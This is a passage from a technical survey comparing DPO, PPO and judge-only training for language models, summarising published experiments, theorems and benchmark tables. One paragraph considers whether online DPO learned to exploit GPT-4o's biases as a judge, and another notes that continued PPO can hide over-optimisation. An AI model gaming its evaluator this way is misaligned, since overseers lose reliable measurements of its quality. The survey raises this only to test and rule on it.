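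Iterative DPO was slightly ahead of PPO on safety, but its responses were much less helpful. Ordinary DPO's results depended heavily on how the researchers prepared the data. When they removed only the pairs in which both responses were unsafe, its helpfulness was +2.46, but 80.8% of its responses were safe. Removing the pairs in which both were safe raised safety to 95.8% but left no examples of one safe answer being more helpful than another.

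On the programming problems, PPO and iterative DPO both learned from test cases that checked whether the code worked, so a flawed reward model cannot explain the gap between them. Ordinary DPO, trained on correct and incorrect programs from the dataset, ended up writing many meaningless snippets and scored zero. Its training seems to have collapsed, possibly because of severe likelihood displacement, so the score is probably not a fair measure of what DPO can do.

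PPO also needed careful tuning. A model trained with basic PPO solved only 18.0% of the introductory problems, less than half as many as the model it started from. The score reached 44.4% with rescaled advantages, much larger batches and a reference model that was gradually updated towards the policy. Even with tuning, PPO did not improve the 7-billion-parameter version of Code Llama on these problems. A comparison using untuned PPO could easily have favoured DPO.

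### PPO's lead with the same data

In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared the methods more closely by training the 13-billion-parameter Tulu 2 model with each one on the same labelled pairs from five datasets. They tested the resulting models on 11 benchmarks. PPO had the higher overall average with every training dataset, but its mean lead was only 0.7 points. Its lead was up to 2.5% in mathematics and up to 1.2% in general domains.

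On two of the datasets, PPO led DPO by only 0.1 and 0.3 points. PPO led by an average of 2.9 points in coding and 1.3 in reasoning. It also led by 2.3 points in safety, but nearly all of that came from one dataset, Chatbot Arena, and DPO was slightly safer on three of the other four. DPO led in truthfulness by an average of 2.5 points, and by 8 points on one dataset.

The PPO models were far more likely to write out their reasoning on maths problems, which may explain some of their lead there. The choice of data mattered much more than the method. Across 14 preference datasets, DPO's overall score ranged from 51.5 to 61.0.

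Ivison and colleagues also tested whether a better judge makes PPO's policy write better. They trained reward models of two sizes, either on UltraFeedback alone or on a mixture of datasets, and used each one in PPO:

| Reward model | Accuracy on RewardBench | Gain from choosing the best of 16 responses | GSM8K maths score after PPO | Overall score after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, UltraFeedback | 61.0 | +5.8 | 53.0 | 62.2 |
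| 13B, mixture | 79.8 | +7.3 | 51.0 | 61.6 |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | 73.6 | +10.3 | 58.0 | 62.8 |
| 70B, mixture | 73.9 | +9.5 | 51.5 | 61.8 |

A more accurate reward model doesn't guarantee a better policy, even when PPO trains the policy directly on that model's scores. The reward model with the highest accuracy produced the policy with the lowest overall score. The larger UltraFeedback model nearly doubled the gain from choosing among finished responses, but using it in PPO raised the overall score by only 0.6 points, mostly through mathematics.

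PPO can also learn from prompts that have no labelled responses, because the reward model scores whatever the policy writes. Training on prompts from the GSM8K training set with a 70B reward model raised the maths score to 62%, from 46% before preference training. The 13B UltraFeedback reward model did worse with maths prompts than with the kind of prompts it had trained on. Continued PPO training raised some benchmark scores and lowered others, so a developer who followed only one benchmark could miss over-optimisation.

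### What developers use now

Developers now often use both kinds of training at different stages. According to Lambert's account of published recipes, Tülu 3, an open model from November 2024, was first trained with a DPO-style method on about a million preference pairs, some of which included its own responses. It was then briefly trained with PPO on about 10,000 prompts whose answers a program could check.

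Two open models from 2025, Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, were trained on preference pairs written by other models. The chosen responses came from Qwen 3 32B and the rejected ones from the much smaller Qwen 3 0.6B. The theory is that a clear difference in quality within each pair matters more than which model wrote the responses.

Reasoning models rely more on reinforcement learning. DeepSeek trained R1 with GRPO on problems whose answers a program could check, and later added a stage that combined such problems with reward models trained on preferences. Xiaomi's MiMo 7B and the larger Qwen 3 models were trained similarly. Newer variants of GRPO change the probability ratio, because ratios for single tokens can be unstable in very large models. Developers of reasoning models still sample from the policy and score its responses, but many omit the value network and KL penalty used in the original PPO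 setup.

Several models from 2026 add a step called multi-teacher on-policy distillation. Developers train specialist models for different subjects, using supervised fine-tuning and extensive reinforcement learning. The final model then writes its own responses and learns from the specialists' predictions about that text. Kimi K3 had nine specialists, and DeepSeek V4 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra each had more than ten. The specialists still judge from outside the policy, but they provide a target for each token instead of a score for the whole response.

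These details come mostly from developers that release their models' weights. The companies behind ChatGPT and Claude have not published their full training recipes, so the public doesn't know how much they still use DPO or PPO.

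## Why learning a separate judge first can give a better generator

PPO's reward model often learns from the same preference pairs that DPO would use directly. In that case it has no information about people's preferences that DPO lacks, and sampling from the policy adds no new human judgments. By the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, processing data can lose information about its source but cannot create any. Training a judge first should therefore at best do no harm, yet it often gives a better policy. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) argue in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that this happens because the judge is easier to learn than the policy, and a simple judge narrows the range of policies that reinforcement learning can end up with.

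### When both methods reach the same policy

Swamy and colleagues first prove that the judge makes no difference under ideal conditions. In the simplest case there is no reference model. Direct training picks the policy π that maximises the sum, over all preference pairs, of

log σ( log π(chosen | x) − log π(rejected | x) )

This is DPO without the reference model, and it treats log π(y | x) as the reward of response y. The two-stage method first picks the reward function r that maximises the same sum with r(x, y) in place of log π(y | x). It then picks the policy with the highest average of r(x, y) − log π(y | x) over its own responses. The second term favours policies with more varied responses.

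Their Theorem 2.2 states that both methods give the same policy if they optimise exactly and the available reward functions are exactly the functions log π for the available policies. This is because both methods begin by maximising the same quantity over the same set of functions, so the best reward function r is log π for the policy π that direct training picks. The best policy for any reward r is proportional to e^r, which here is that same policy.

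Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, A and B, and 80% of raters prefer A. The reward model learns to score A higher than B by ln(4), or about 1.39, and the best policy for that reward writes A 80% of the time. Direct training also gives A a probability of 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. Theorem 2.3 extends this result to DPO with a reference model, provided the model can represent the best possible policy. If the reference model writes A 10% of the time and β = 1, both methods multiply A's odds of 1 to 9 by 4, which raises its probability to 31%.

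The 2025 proofs assume for simplicity that there is a single best solution. A later version of *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, submitted to the ICLR 2026 conference, drops this assumption and proves that the two methods have the same set of best solutions. If the data do not determine some probabilities, as in the earlier A/B/C example, that set can include both the 2% policy and the 20% policy. The theorem does not establish which policy each method would find.

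Swamy and colleagues also prove a related result for supervised fine-tuning. The SPIN method treats human demonstrations as chosen responses and the model's own samples as rejected ones. In its linear form, the samples have no effect on the average update, because a policy's probabilities always add up to 1. That average update is therefore the same as in ordinary supervised fine-tuning.

### The same pairs, loss and starting model

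Swamy and colleagues then compared the methods in practice, keeping the setups as similar as possible. They fine-tuned Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts, then trained the offline policy with DPO on about 93,000 human preference pairs. For the online policy, they first trained an explicit reward model on the same pairs, starting from the same fine-tuned model with one added layer. The fine-tuned model then wrote 25 summaries for each prompt, the reward model ranked them, and the best and worst formed a new pair for DPO.

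Using DPO for both policies removes any difference between the DPO and PPO losses. Swamy and colleagues call the second procedure online DPO, but the model writes all its summaries before training on them, so it is really one round of iterative DPO. GPT-4o compared the resulting summaries with human-written ones on 600 test prompts. The win rates below, from the later version, are averages over three random seeds:

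| Training | Pythia 1.4B | Pythia 2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| Offline DPO | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| Offline DPO, two passes | 52.2% | (not reported) |
| Online DPO from the fine-tuned model | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| Online DPO from the offline DPO model | 59.3% | 59.4% |

With the same number of training steps, online DPO beat offline DPO by 6.4 points with the smaller model and 5.9 with the larger one. The reward model could also improve a policy that had already trained on all the human pairs. With the smaller model, a round of online DPO after offline DPO added 9.6 points, while a second offline pass added 2.5.

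The 2025 version reports a larger gap, of 10 to 12 points, that stayed roughly constant across preference datasets of different sizes. The later version omits that experiment, so about six points is the safer estimate. A single win rate on 600 prompts has a margin of error of about four points, but the gap appeared at both model sizes. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) cites four other studies in which collecting new pairs from the updated model gave much better results than standard DPO.

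Online DPO might have learned to exploit GPT-4o's biases as a judge. To check, Swamy and colleagues scored the policies on the training objective, which combines the likelihood of the human preferences with a KL penalty. A round of online DPO improved this score too. However, the comparison did not control for how the pairs were selected. Each online pair consisted of the best and worst of 25 summaries, whereas the human pairs were not selected this way, so online DPO may have benefited from clearer contrasts as well as from training on the policy's own summaries.

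### Five other explanations

Swamy and colleagues consider five other explanations for the gap. Their evidence rules out some of these more convincingly than others.

Tang and colleagues concluded that training on the policy's own responses is valuable in itself. Swamy and colleagues object that the reward model's labels for those responses add no information beyond what was already in the human pairs or the starting model. Given the reward model, one could in theory compute the best policy without sampling. However, this argument only concerns what information is available, and samples might still make that information easier to use.

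Xu and colleagues suggested that offline training faces a harder optimisation problem. Both policies here used the same loss, so the loss cannot explain the gap, but redundant samples could still make the search easier, just as filling in extra squares makes a Sudoku easier even if the original clues already determine the solution. To test this, Swamy and colleagues generated summaries for additional prompts, nearly tripling the online training data. The win rate rose only from 56.1% to 56.6% for the smaller model and from 60.8% to 61.2% for the larger one. More redundant samples evidently helped little, though the original set may already have provided most of the benefit.

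Song and colleagues' coverage result suggests that offline DPO does worse because it controls drift from the reference model less reliably. Swamy and colleagues accept that this contributes to the gap but doubt it is the whole cause. Adding a KL penalty on fresh samples does not fully close the gap, and SimPO, an offline method with no reference model, does well on several benchmarks.

They also point out that both of their procedures used the same form of regularisation. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because DPO's loss includes only the responses in its training pairs. In online DPO, those responses are the policy's own summaries, so the same formula gives more control over what the policy writes.

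Reward models might make better use of varied training data than policies do. To test this, Swamy and colleagues replaced the human-labelled pairs, whose summaries came from many models, with pairs that the fine-tuned model wrote and GPT-4o labelled. Online DPO still did better. Offline DPO won 56.8% of comparisons, while online DPO won 58.8% when it started from the fine-tuned model and 65.2% when it started from the offline DPO model. They emphasise the last result, a gain of 8.4 points over offline DPO.

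At equal training steps, however, the online lead shrank from 6.4 points to 2.0. This suggests that the original gap arose partly because other models had written the offline pairs. The result gives some support to Tang and colleagues' view, although GPT-4o's labels also differ from human ones.

**Better generalisation.** Explicit reward models may judge new responses better than implicit rewards do, and Swamy and colleagues confirmed this. On held-out human pairs, the 1.4B explicit reward model had a likelihood of 0.593 and DPO's implicit reward 0.526, where giving both responses the same score would yield 0.5. The explicit model was also better at choosing the best of several new summaries. They object that this still leaves the difference between the two judges unexplained, since both started from the same model and were trained on the same pairs.

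### Why a judge might be simpler than a policy

Swamy and colleagues' explanation assumes that the task has a generation-verification gap and that neural networks need fewer examples to learn simple rules than complicated ones. The second assumption is necessary because, under the conditions of their theorems, there are as many possible judges as possible policies, so their number gives no reason to expect the judge to need less data.

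They illustrate the idea with a maze. A judge can learn from a few examples that a good route reaches the exit without going through a wall. A policy must learn which way to turn at every point, so it needs examples that cover the whole maze.

A language model faces a similar problem at each token. Suppose a response consists of an opening and an ending, and its reward is 1 if the ending is good and 0 otherwise. The reference model reaches a good ending 50% of the time after opening X but only 1% of the time after opening Y. With β = 0.1, the best policy multiplies the odds of X against Y by

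(0.5 × e¹⁰ + 0.5) / (0.01 × e¹⁰ + 0.99) ≈ 50

The judge only has to recognise a good ending, but the policy must also learn how likely each opening is to lead to one. That likelihood depends on the reference model as well as on people's preferences. In reinforcement learning, a Q-value is the value of an action, including its later consequences. DPO has to learn these Q-values directly from preference pairs, while PPO can learn the simpler reward first and then use samples to work out what it implies for each token.

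The simple judge also limits which policies the second stage can return. Let R_sim be the set of simple reward functions and Π(R_sim) the set of policies optimal for at least one of them. DPO searches all policies, including ones that are optimal only for complicated rewards. Reinforcement learning on a simple reward model returns a policy in Π(R_sim) if it optimises exactly. This is the policy in Π(R_sim) that best fits the preference pairs, provided the model can represent every policy in that set (Theorem 3.1).

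An offline method restricted to Π(R_sim) would therefore do just as well. The only way Swamy and colleagues know to impose that restriction is to learn a simple judge and then optimise a policy against it. The theorem does not prove that real reward models are simple or that the best policy is in Π(R_sim). If people's preferences are complicated, a simple judge could exclude the best policies.

The best direct evidence that judging summaries is simple comes from varying the size of the reward model. A 1.4B reward model was about as good as a 6.9B one at choosing among summaries from a 6.9B policy. Larger reward models did not help a 1.4B policy either, but larger policies wrote better summaries. However, a lack of data could have limited all the reward models equally, and parameter count is only a rough guide to the complexity of what a network has learned.

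### Two tests that try to remove the advantage

If the hypothesis is right, online training should stop helping when judging is no longer simpler than writing. Swamy and colleagues tested this in two ways, both times adding a round of online DPO to the 1.4B model after offline DPO.

They first made writing easier by asking for two-word summaries. If a summary were a single token, the model would have no later tokens to plan for, and a reward could be converted directly into a policy. Two-word summaries come close to that. GPT-4o wrote and ranked the training pairs and wrote the summaries used for comparison. Offline DPO raised the win rate from 6.3% to 21.9%, and online DPO raised it to 23.2%. Online DPO's advantage over offline DPO was only 1.3 points, compared with 9.6 points for full-length summaries.

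The other test made judging harder by scoring summaries with ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a summary shares, in the same order, with a human-written reference summary. A perfect judge would need to know the reference summary for every post, and a model that knew those summaries could copy them. Online DPO did not improve on offline DPO, scoring 0.352 against 0.354. The offline policy still had room to improve, since a second offline pass reached 0.358.

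Both results match the prediction, but other explanations could also account for them. There are far fewer possible two-word summaries than full-length ones, so a fixed dataset covers a larger share of them, and the policy has less room to drift away from the data. An explanation based on coverage would therefore also predict a smaller gap. In the ROUGE-L test, the reward model had to predict the wording of summaries it was not given. It may have been inaccurate, in which case online training would not help under most of the other explanations either.

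The experiment on dataset size is also hard to interpret. If the hypothesis is right, the gap should vanish with unlimited data, because enough preference pairs would determine the whole policy. The gap stayed constant, which Swamy and colleagues attribute to their dataset still being far too small. This is plausible, but it means the hypothesis would have fitted a shrinking gap as well as a constant one.

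Tasks that need more planning, such as long conversations or work by AI agents, would be a more demanding test. Swamy and colleagues predict a larger online advantage on such tasks but did not test this prediction.

### The dispute over implicit rewards

Swamy and colleagues use the generation-verification gap to explain why online training produces better policies and why implicit rewards judge held-out pairs less accurately than explicit ones. Razin and colleagues reject this explanation for reward accuracy but accept that it may be right about policy quality.

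Swamy and colleagues argue that an implicit reward ranks less accurately because it has to learn something as complicated as a generator. Razin and colleagues' theorem and their Hamiltonian cycle experiment contradict this. At least for its task, the experiment also counts against the weaker claim that learning to rank through a policy is possible but takes more data, because the implicit reward did no worse than the explicit one with the same data.

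Swamy and colleagues' accuracy measurements do not establish the cause either. They trained the explicit reward models with ten times the learning rate and half the batch size of the DPO models. They chose DPO's low learning rate because it improved performance, but it may not be the best rate for ranking.

Their likelihood measure depends on the size of the margins as well as on whether the ranking is correct. With β = 0.05, a policy that has raised the odds of the chosen response by a factor of e² scores only 0.525 on that pair. Training the policy without a reference model and with a different β raised the likelihood from 0.526 to 0.567 in the 1.4B model and from 0.545 to 0.598 in the 2.8B model, compared with 0.593 and 0.610 for the explicit models. These changes closed more than half of the gap at both sizes, even though the policy still had to assign a probability to every token.

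Razin and colleagues' alternative explanation is that implicit rewards depend too much on particular words. They suggest that this could also make DPO policies write worse. If so, the generation-verification gap would not be the only reason online training does better.

They also found that explicit reward models give responses more widely separated rewards. On chat data similar to the training data, two responses' rewards differed by an average of 1.01 standard deviations for explicit models and 0.81 for implicit ones. Earlier theoretical work showed that small differences in reward can slow reinforcement learning. The larger differences might therefore favour explicit rewards in PPO, but they cannot explain Swamy and colleagues' result, because those policies learned only which summary ranked higher, not by how much.

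The generation-verification gap is therefore a poor general explanation for why implicit rewards are less accurate. It is still a plausible explanation for differences in policy quality, which Razin and colleagues' experiment did not test. Their result also removes one possible objection to this second explanation, because high reward accuracy after offline training does not rule out a benefit from a separate judge.

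### When a separate judge helps or hurts

Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, examine what happens when the models cannot represent the ideal reward or policy. They compare DPO with the two-stage method, assuming unlimited data and exact optimisation:

| Can the reward model represent the true reward? | Can the policy model represent the best policy? | Result |
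|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Both methods are equally good |
| Yes | No | The two-stage method is at least as good, and sometimes better |
| No | Yes | DPO is at least as good, and sometimes better |
| No | No | Either can be better |

A policy that cannot match the ideal one will make some errors. DPO leads to the errors that do the least damage to its predictions about pairs from the reference model, while reinforcement learning with an accurate reward leads to those that do the least harm in the text the policy will write. But if the reward model is too limited, reinforcement learning optimises the wrong goal. DPO avoids that problem by learning directly from the preferences.

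Shi and colleagues tested these cases with GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters), using an existing safety reward model as the source of true preferences. They weakened the policy by freezing half of its layers, and weakened the judge by training only its last block and output layer. The two-stage method did better with an accurate judge and a weak policy, and online DPO did better with a weak judge and a strong policy. When both were weak, the two-stage method did worse, probably because its judge was especially limited. These results fit the theory, but the models are small and the researchers created the limitations artificially.

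They think a weak judge may also explain why DPO beat PPO in an experiment in the original DPO paper, where the reward model was built on GPT-2 Large. But in practice, a judge much smaller than the policy may often be adequate. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained with PPO, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters and a policy with 175 billion.

Shi and colleagues prove that online DPO may be no better than offline DPO when the policy model is too limited, and they cite Swamy and colleagues' ROUGE-L test as an example. That would explain the ROUGE-L result by the limits of the 1.4B policy rather than the complexity of the judge. The test used only one policy size and one training method, so it cannot separate the two explanations.

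Shi and colleagues also show how a separate judge could need less data than DPO, even if both models can represent the right answer. In their example, a response has two tokens, and the part of the reward that depends on the first token uses only k of d features. A reward model that searches for a rule with few features has an error of about k × log(d) / n after n comparisons. DPO's error is at least proportional to d / n, because the first token's Q-value combines the reward with the reference model's behaviour and so can depend on all d features. With k = 10 and d = 1,000, and ignoring constants, DPO would need about 14 times as many comparisons to reach the same error.

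This proves, under narrow conditions, that the advantage Swamy and colleagues describe can exist. The bound on DPO's error requires n to be roughly d² or more, which is about a million comparisons in this example. Fitting the reward model also requires searching for the few relevant features, which is generally impractical when d is large. The practical alternative has a weaker guarantee, an error of about √(k × log(d) / n), which is too large to prove an advantage at that sample size. Razin and colleagues object that the result relies on unusual models and an estimation method tailored to the task.

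In experiments with 1,000 to 9,000 safety comparisons, GPT-2 Large learned preferences better as an explicit reward model than through DPO, especially with less data. This more directly supports the claim that judges need less data. But the experiments measured the quality of the learned reward, so they do not settle whether the same effect explains the difference in writing.

### A related result for demonstrations

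In supervised fine-tuning, too, a model can learn what counts as good rather than how a particular writer behaves. A maths problem can have millions of correct solutions that differ in method or wording, and a model needs to write only one. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (Joshi, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows that a simple rule for correctness is a weaker assumption than a simple policy for the person writing the solutions.

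Many different policies can be perfect under the same rule for correctness. Suppose each of 100 questions has ten correct answers, and a policy answers each question by picking at random from some subset of them. There are about 10³⁰¹ such policies, and all of them always answer correctly.

Joshi and colleagues prove that maximising the likelihood of the demonstrations, as supervised fine-tuning does, can fail when only the rule for correctness is simple. They give another method that succeeds with a number of demonstrations proportional to log |R| / ε, where |R| is the number of possible reward functions and ε is the acceptable error. This number doesn't depend on how many possible answers there are. With 1,000 possible reward functions and an error of 1%, it is about 700, ignoring constants.

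This supports the idea that modelling rewards can take less data than modelling a writer, but the theorem is about correct demonstrations, not preference pairs. It also gives no useful guarantee for a large neural network without a further assumption of simplicity. If R included every setting of a reward model with a billion 32-bit parameters, the formula would require trillions of demonstrations.

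## Models trained only to give verdicts, tested on their own answers

Judge-only training rewards a model for correct verdicts and never for its own answers, so it is the most direct test of whether judging can improve generation through shared weights. In several experiments from 2025 and 2026, the model's answers improved, sometimes by about as much as when training rewarded the answers directly, but they did not improve in an experiment on programming.

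### A model that judges its own maths answers

*Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained three instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models on about 17,000 maths problems with known answers. In each training step, the current model wrote eight answers to every problem in a batch, and a program labelled each one right or wrong. The program discarded malformed answers and any problem the model got wrong all eight times. It then selected 128 answers to varied problems, half right and half wrong.

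The model reads each problem with its answer, reasons about it and writes a verdict. Only correct verdicts earn a reward, and GRPO updates the weights. For comparison, the researchers trained the same models with rewards for correct answers, using the same batch size and number of steps. They then tested both versions on six maths benchmarks:

| Model size | Accuracy, generation training | Accuracy, judge-only training | Tokens per response, generation training | Tokens per response, judge-only training |
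|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 20.2% | 21.7% | 1,604 | 1,227 |
| 3B | 28.5% | 29.5% | 3,273 | 1,936 |
| 7B | 38.9% | 38.4% | 4,458 | 1,152 |

The two kinds of training were about equally good in this experiment, with only small differences in accuracy. At 7B, generation training came out ahead because of AIME25, a competition with only 30 problems, where it led by 18.1% to 11.7%. Without AIME25, judge-only training would lead by 43.8% to 43.1%.

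Judge-only training still uses the known answers, since each label shows whether a particular answer is right, even though the model is never rewarded for writing that answer. The paper's notation separates the answer the judge reads from the reasoning that led to it. If the judge sees only the final answer, it may have to solve the problem again to check it.

### What the untrained models could already do

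The main comparison omits the untrained models, so equal scores could mean that both kinds of training helped or that neither did. Chen, Wang and colleagues give a partial baseline for the 1.5B model in another experiment, which took the most common of 32 answers to each problem:

| 1.5B model | AIME25 | MATH500 | OlympiadBench | Minerva | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 3.3% | 52.2% | 22.4% | 14.3% | 23.1% |
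| Generation training | 0.0% | 54.2% | 23.4% | 15.8% | 23.4% |
| Judge-only training | 3.3% | 55.2% | 25.8% | 16.2% | 25.1% |

Judge-only training raised the average by about two points, compared with only 0.3 for generation training. Taking the most common answer can hide improvements in single answers, so generation training may have helped more than the 0.3 suggests. Even so, it seems to have been a weak baseline at this size.

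*VeriThinker* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested the untrained 7B model on MATH500 at the same sampling temperature and reported a score of 78.6%. That is higher than the 74.7% after judge-only training and the 70.9% after generation training. The prompts and marking rules may have differed, so this doesn't show that training made the model worse, but it leaves little evidence that either method improved the 7B model on this benchmark.

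On MATH500, the untrained 7B model used 635 tokens per response, the judge-only model 783 and the generation-trained model 2,437. Generation training made the model much wordier, so the judge-only model's shorter responses probably don't mean that judge-only training made it more concise.

A separate test gives better evidence that judge-only training changed how a model solves problems. Chen, Wang and colleagues took partial solutions to 1,545 problems, had GPT-4.1 insert mistakes, and asked the models to continue the flawed solutions. The judge-only model reached the right answer significantly more often than the untrained model, while generation training helped only marginally.

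### An experiment with a full baseline

In *JudgeRLVR*, Duo, Li and colleagues (2026) report scores from before and after the reinforcement learning. They used 113,000 maths problems and a larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, which they had first fine-tuned on worked solutions. The judge read a finished solution without the long reasoning that preceded it, wrote its own analysis, and ended with a 1 for correct or a 0 for incorrect.

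Their main method trains the model to judge for 145 steps and then to generate for 105. They compared it with 250 steps of generation training, with judge-only training, and with a version that replaced the judging stage with an equal mixture of both tasks:

| Training | Five maths benchmarks | Five other benchmarks | Tokens per maths response |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.0% | 74.5% | 22,600 |
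| Generation only | 76.1% | 73.7% | 23,400 |
| Judging only | 75.9% | 77.8% | 22,400 |
| Judging, then generation | 79.8% | 78.1% | 14,800 |
| Mixture, then generation | 79.7% | 75.0% | 16,400 |

Duo and colleagues conclude that better judging does not reliably lead to better generation. They report that the judge-only model had clearly lower maths accuracy and much longer responses, but this is relative to the model that had both stages of training. Compared with the starting model, the judge-only model did better on nine of the ten benchmarks, and its maths responses were about the same length. On the tenth, MATH500, accuracy fell from 97.4% to 97.2%, but there was little room to improve.

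The judge-only model gained almost as much on maths as the model trained to solve the problems (1.9 points against 2.1). On the other benchmarks, which cover science, coding, logic, general knowledge and following instructions, it gained 3.3 points while the generation-trained model lost 0.8. If the judge-only model is the one produced by the judging stage, it made these gains in 145 steps rather than 250. The researchers' summary therefore understates the evidence for transfer, although their caution is justified in one respect, because judging alone did not bring the higher maths accuracy and shorter responses that came from adding a generation stage.

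The paper concludes that judging improves a model more than solving the same problems does, but the judge-only maths score does not support this.

Some of the gains may have little to do with recognising correct mathematics. One of the largest, from 80.6% to 85.9%, was on IFEval, which tests how well a model follows precise instructions about things such as format. Unlike the generation prompt, the judging prompt asked for a concise analysis, and training on it may have changed the model's general habits. Duo and colleagues found that the starting model assigned steadily lower probability to the trained model's outputs as judge training went on. They interpret this as a change of style, but if those outputs were verdicts, part of the change could reflect the different task.

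### Separating judgment from format

Reinforcement learning on verdicts also trains a model to reason before it answers and to present its conclusion in a fixed format. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LLaVA-Critic-R1*, measured how much this contributes. They trained Qwen-2.5-VL-7B, a model that answers questions about images, on 40,000 pairs of answers written by other models. People or a GPT model had marked the better answer in each pair. A correct verdict earned 90% of the reward and the right format earned the other 10%.

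A control model received rewards only for the format. The researchers also tested a model trained to answer questions, using 70,000 examples. The averages below keep the tests of answering separate from the two tests of judging:

| Training | 22 tests of answering | 2 tests of judging |
|---|---|---|
| None, but prompted to reason first | 53.7 | 62.0 |
| Format only | 54.0 | 62.6 |
| Judging only | 56.4 | 68.1 |
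| Generation only | 56.7 | 57.2 |

Format training accounts for only about 0.3 of the 2.7 points that judge-only training added. Wang, Li and colleagues think much of the rest comes from better perception, since a judge must look for details in the image that contradict an answer. Scores on general perception tests fit this explanation. Format training left the average at 57.4, while judge-only training raised it to 60.7.

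Judge-only training again came close to generation training, this time with an untrained baseline and fewer examples. Judging and answering improved together for about the first 200 steps, but answering peaked at around step 350 and then declined.

### No gain in programming

The clearest negative result comes from *Critique-Coder* (Ruan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), which trained Qwen3-4B to decide whether a program solves a given problem, rewarding each correct verdict. The model averaged 44.8 across five coding scores before training, 44.5 after judge-only training and 45.7 after training to write programs. On the hard part of BigCodeBench, judge-only training lowered the score from 20.9 to 17.6.

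Although it failed on other tests, judge-only training matched generation training on LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems, where both raised the score from 54.2 to 56.6.

Ruan and colleagues suspect that too much judge training makes a model inclined to evaluate rather than produce complete solutions. The type of task may also matter. A careful check of a maths answer can contain nearly everything a solution needs, but a judge can reject a program after finding one input that breaks it, without writing any code.

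The labels were also imperfect. A program counted as correct if it passed more than 80% of its tests, because slow tests sometimes made correct programs fail. Training therefore rewarded the model for accepting some faulty programs, which could be especially harmful on hard problems.

### Why a written verdict differs from DPO's implicit one

The model writes nothing during DPO training, but a model that learns to write verdicts has to produce an analysis first, and the reward applies to that text too. Leaving out clipping, the update for one judgment is

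A × [∇ log π(analysis | problem, answer) + ∇ log π(verdict | problem, answer, analysis)]

where A is the verdict's advantage within its group, as in GRPO.

Suppose the problem is 17 × 24 and the proposed answer is 398. The model might write that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68, so the product is 408 and the answer is wrong. The update makes this whole text more probable, including the multiplication. Solving the problem would involve the same multiplication, so learning to judge is partly practice at solving. DPO training on the pair "408" and "398" would raise the probability of "408" relative to "398" without any practice at multiplying.

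Practice at judging teaches a model to solve problems less reliably than practice at solving them. When half the answers are right, a guessed verdict earns the reward half the time, so training sometimes strengthens a faulty analysis that happened to end in the correct verdict. When the model has to solve the problem itself, a faulty calculation is much less likely to produce the right number.

*VeriThinker* removed the rehearsal and still found a benefit. Chen, Ma and colleagues gave models about 340,000 maths problems with solutions and trained them to reply with one of two fixed sentences, one accepting the solution and the other rejecting it. There was no analysis to strengthen, so only the second term of the update had a counterpart in this training. The table shows average accuracy on MATH500 and two years of AIME for three reasoning models:

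| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Change in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 62.3% | 64.0% | −30% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 71.2% | 74.3% | −34% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 55.1% | 55.5% | −24% |

They also trained three models that do not reason at length. Accuracy rose in all six comparisons, by 0.5 to 3.2 points. The gains are small but consistent, so they are unlikely to be due to chance.

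The researchers then varied the replies to find out what the 7B reasoning model had learned. When they replaced the sentences with "Yes" and "No", or with the arbitrary words "North" and "South", the model's responses still became shorter with no loss of accuracy. The same happened when they swapped the labels, so that the model learned to accept wrong solutions and reject right ones. Random labels did not shorten the responses. The benefit therefore depended on learning to tell right solutions from wrong ones, but the model did not have to learn which kind to approve of.

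Chen, Ma and colleagues think verdict training helps a reasoning model decide when to check its work. They took correct partial solutions to 50 problems and measured the probability that the next word was "Wait", which often introduces a check. Verdict training made "Wait" much less likely after these correct solutions. When they inserted an error, such as changing 3 × 7 = 21 to 3 × 7 = 27, the verdict-trained model's probability of writing "Wait" was about one percentage point higher than the original model's. A model trained to imitate shorter solutions became less likely to write "Wait" with or without an error, and its accuracy fell.

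Training on verdicts could therefore improve a model's answers by giving it practice at the steps of a solution and by changing the internal features that distinguish correct work from incorrect work. *VeriThinker* is evidence for the second effect. No experiment described here measures how much each effect contributes when a model writes a full analysis.

### Solutions and critiques from other models

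Judge training often exposes a model to another model's solutions, which could improve its own answers for reasons unrelated to judging. In Duo and colleagues' experiment, half the candidate solutions came from a different reasoning model, MiMo-7B RL. The training did not directly reward copying those solutions, but the judge could restate their methods in its analysis, and training would then reinforce those methods.

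Other results suggest this is not the main explanation. Chen, Wang and colleagues used only the model's own answers, and their 1.5B model still improved. Ruan and colleagues used programs from a model that solved fewer of the training problems than the one they were training, and found no overall gain.

The problem is more serious in Wang, Yue and Chen (2025), in *Critique Fine-Tuning*, because the critiques themselves came from a stronger model. They took 50,000 questions with unreliable answers from the web and had GPT-4o write a critique of each answer. They then trained models to imitate the critiques by supervised fine-tuning. This is not judge-only training in the strict sense, since the model learns every word of a critique, including any corrections. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the averages on six maths benchmarks were:

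| Training text | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 37.8% |
| Original answers | 35.1% |
| Answers that GPT-4o had judged correct | 40.4% |
| Answers written by GPT-4o | 50.4% |
| Critiques written by GPT-4o mini | 52.0% |
| Critiques written by GPT-4o | 57.1% |

Training on GPT-4o's critiques gave a score 6.7 points higher than training on GPT-4o's answers, with the same teacher in both cases. Length explains little of this lead, because shorter critiques still gave 55.2%. The model also didn't need other people's solutions, since critiques of its own solutions gave 55.1%. But a weaker teacher lowered the score by five points, so the knowledge in the critiques mattered. The critiques worked even though about a fifth of the 50 checked by hand were inaccurate.

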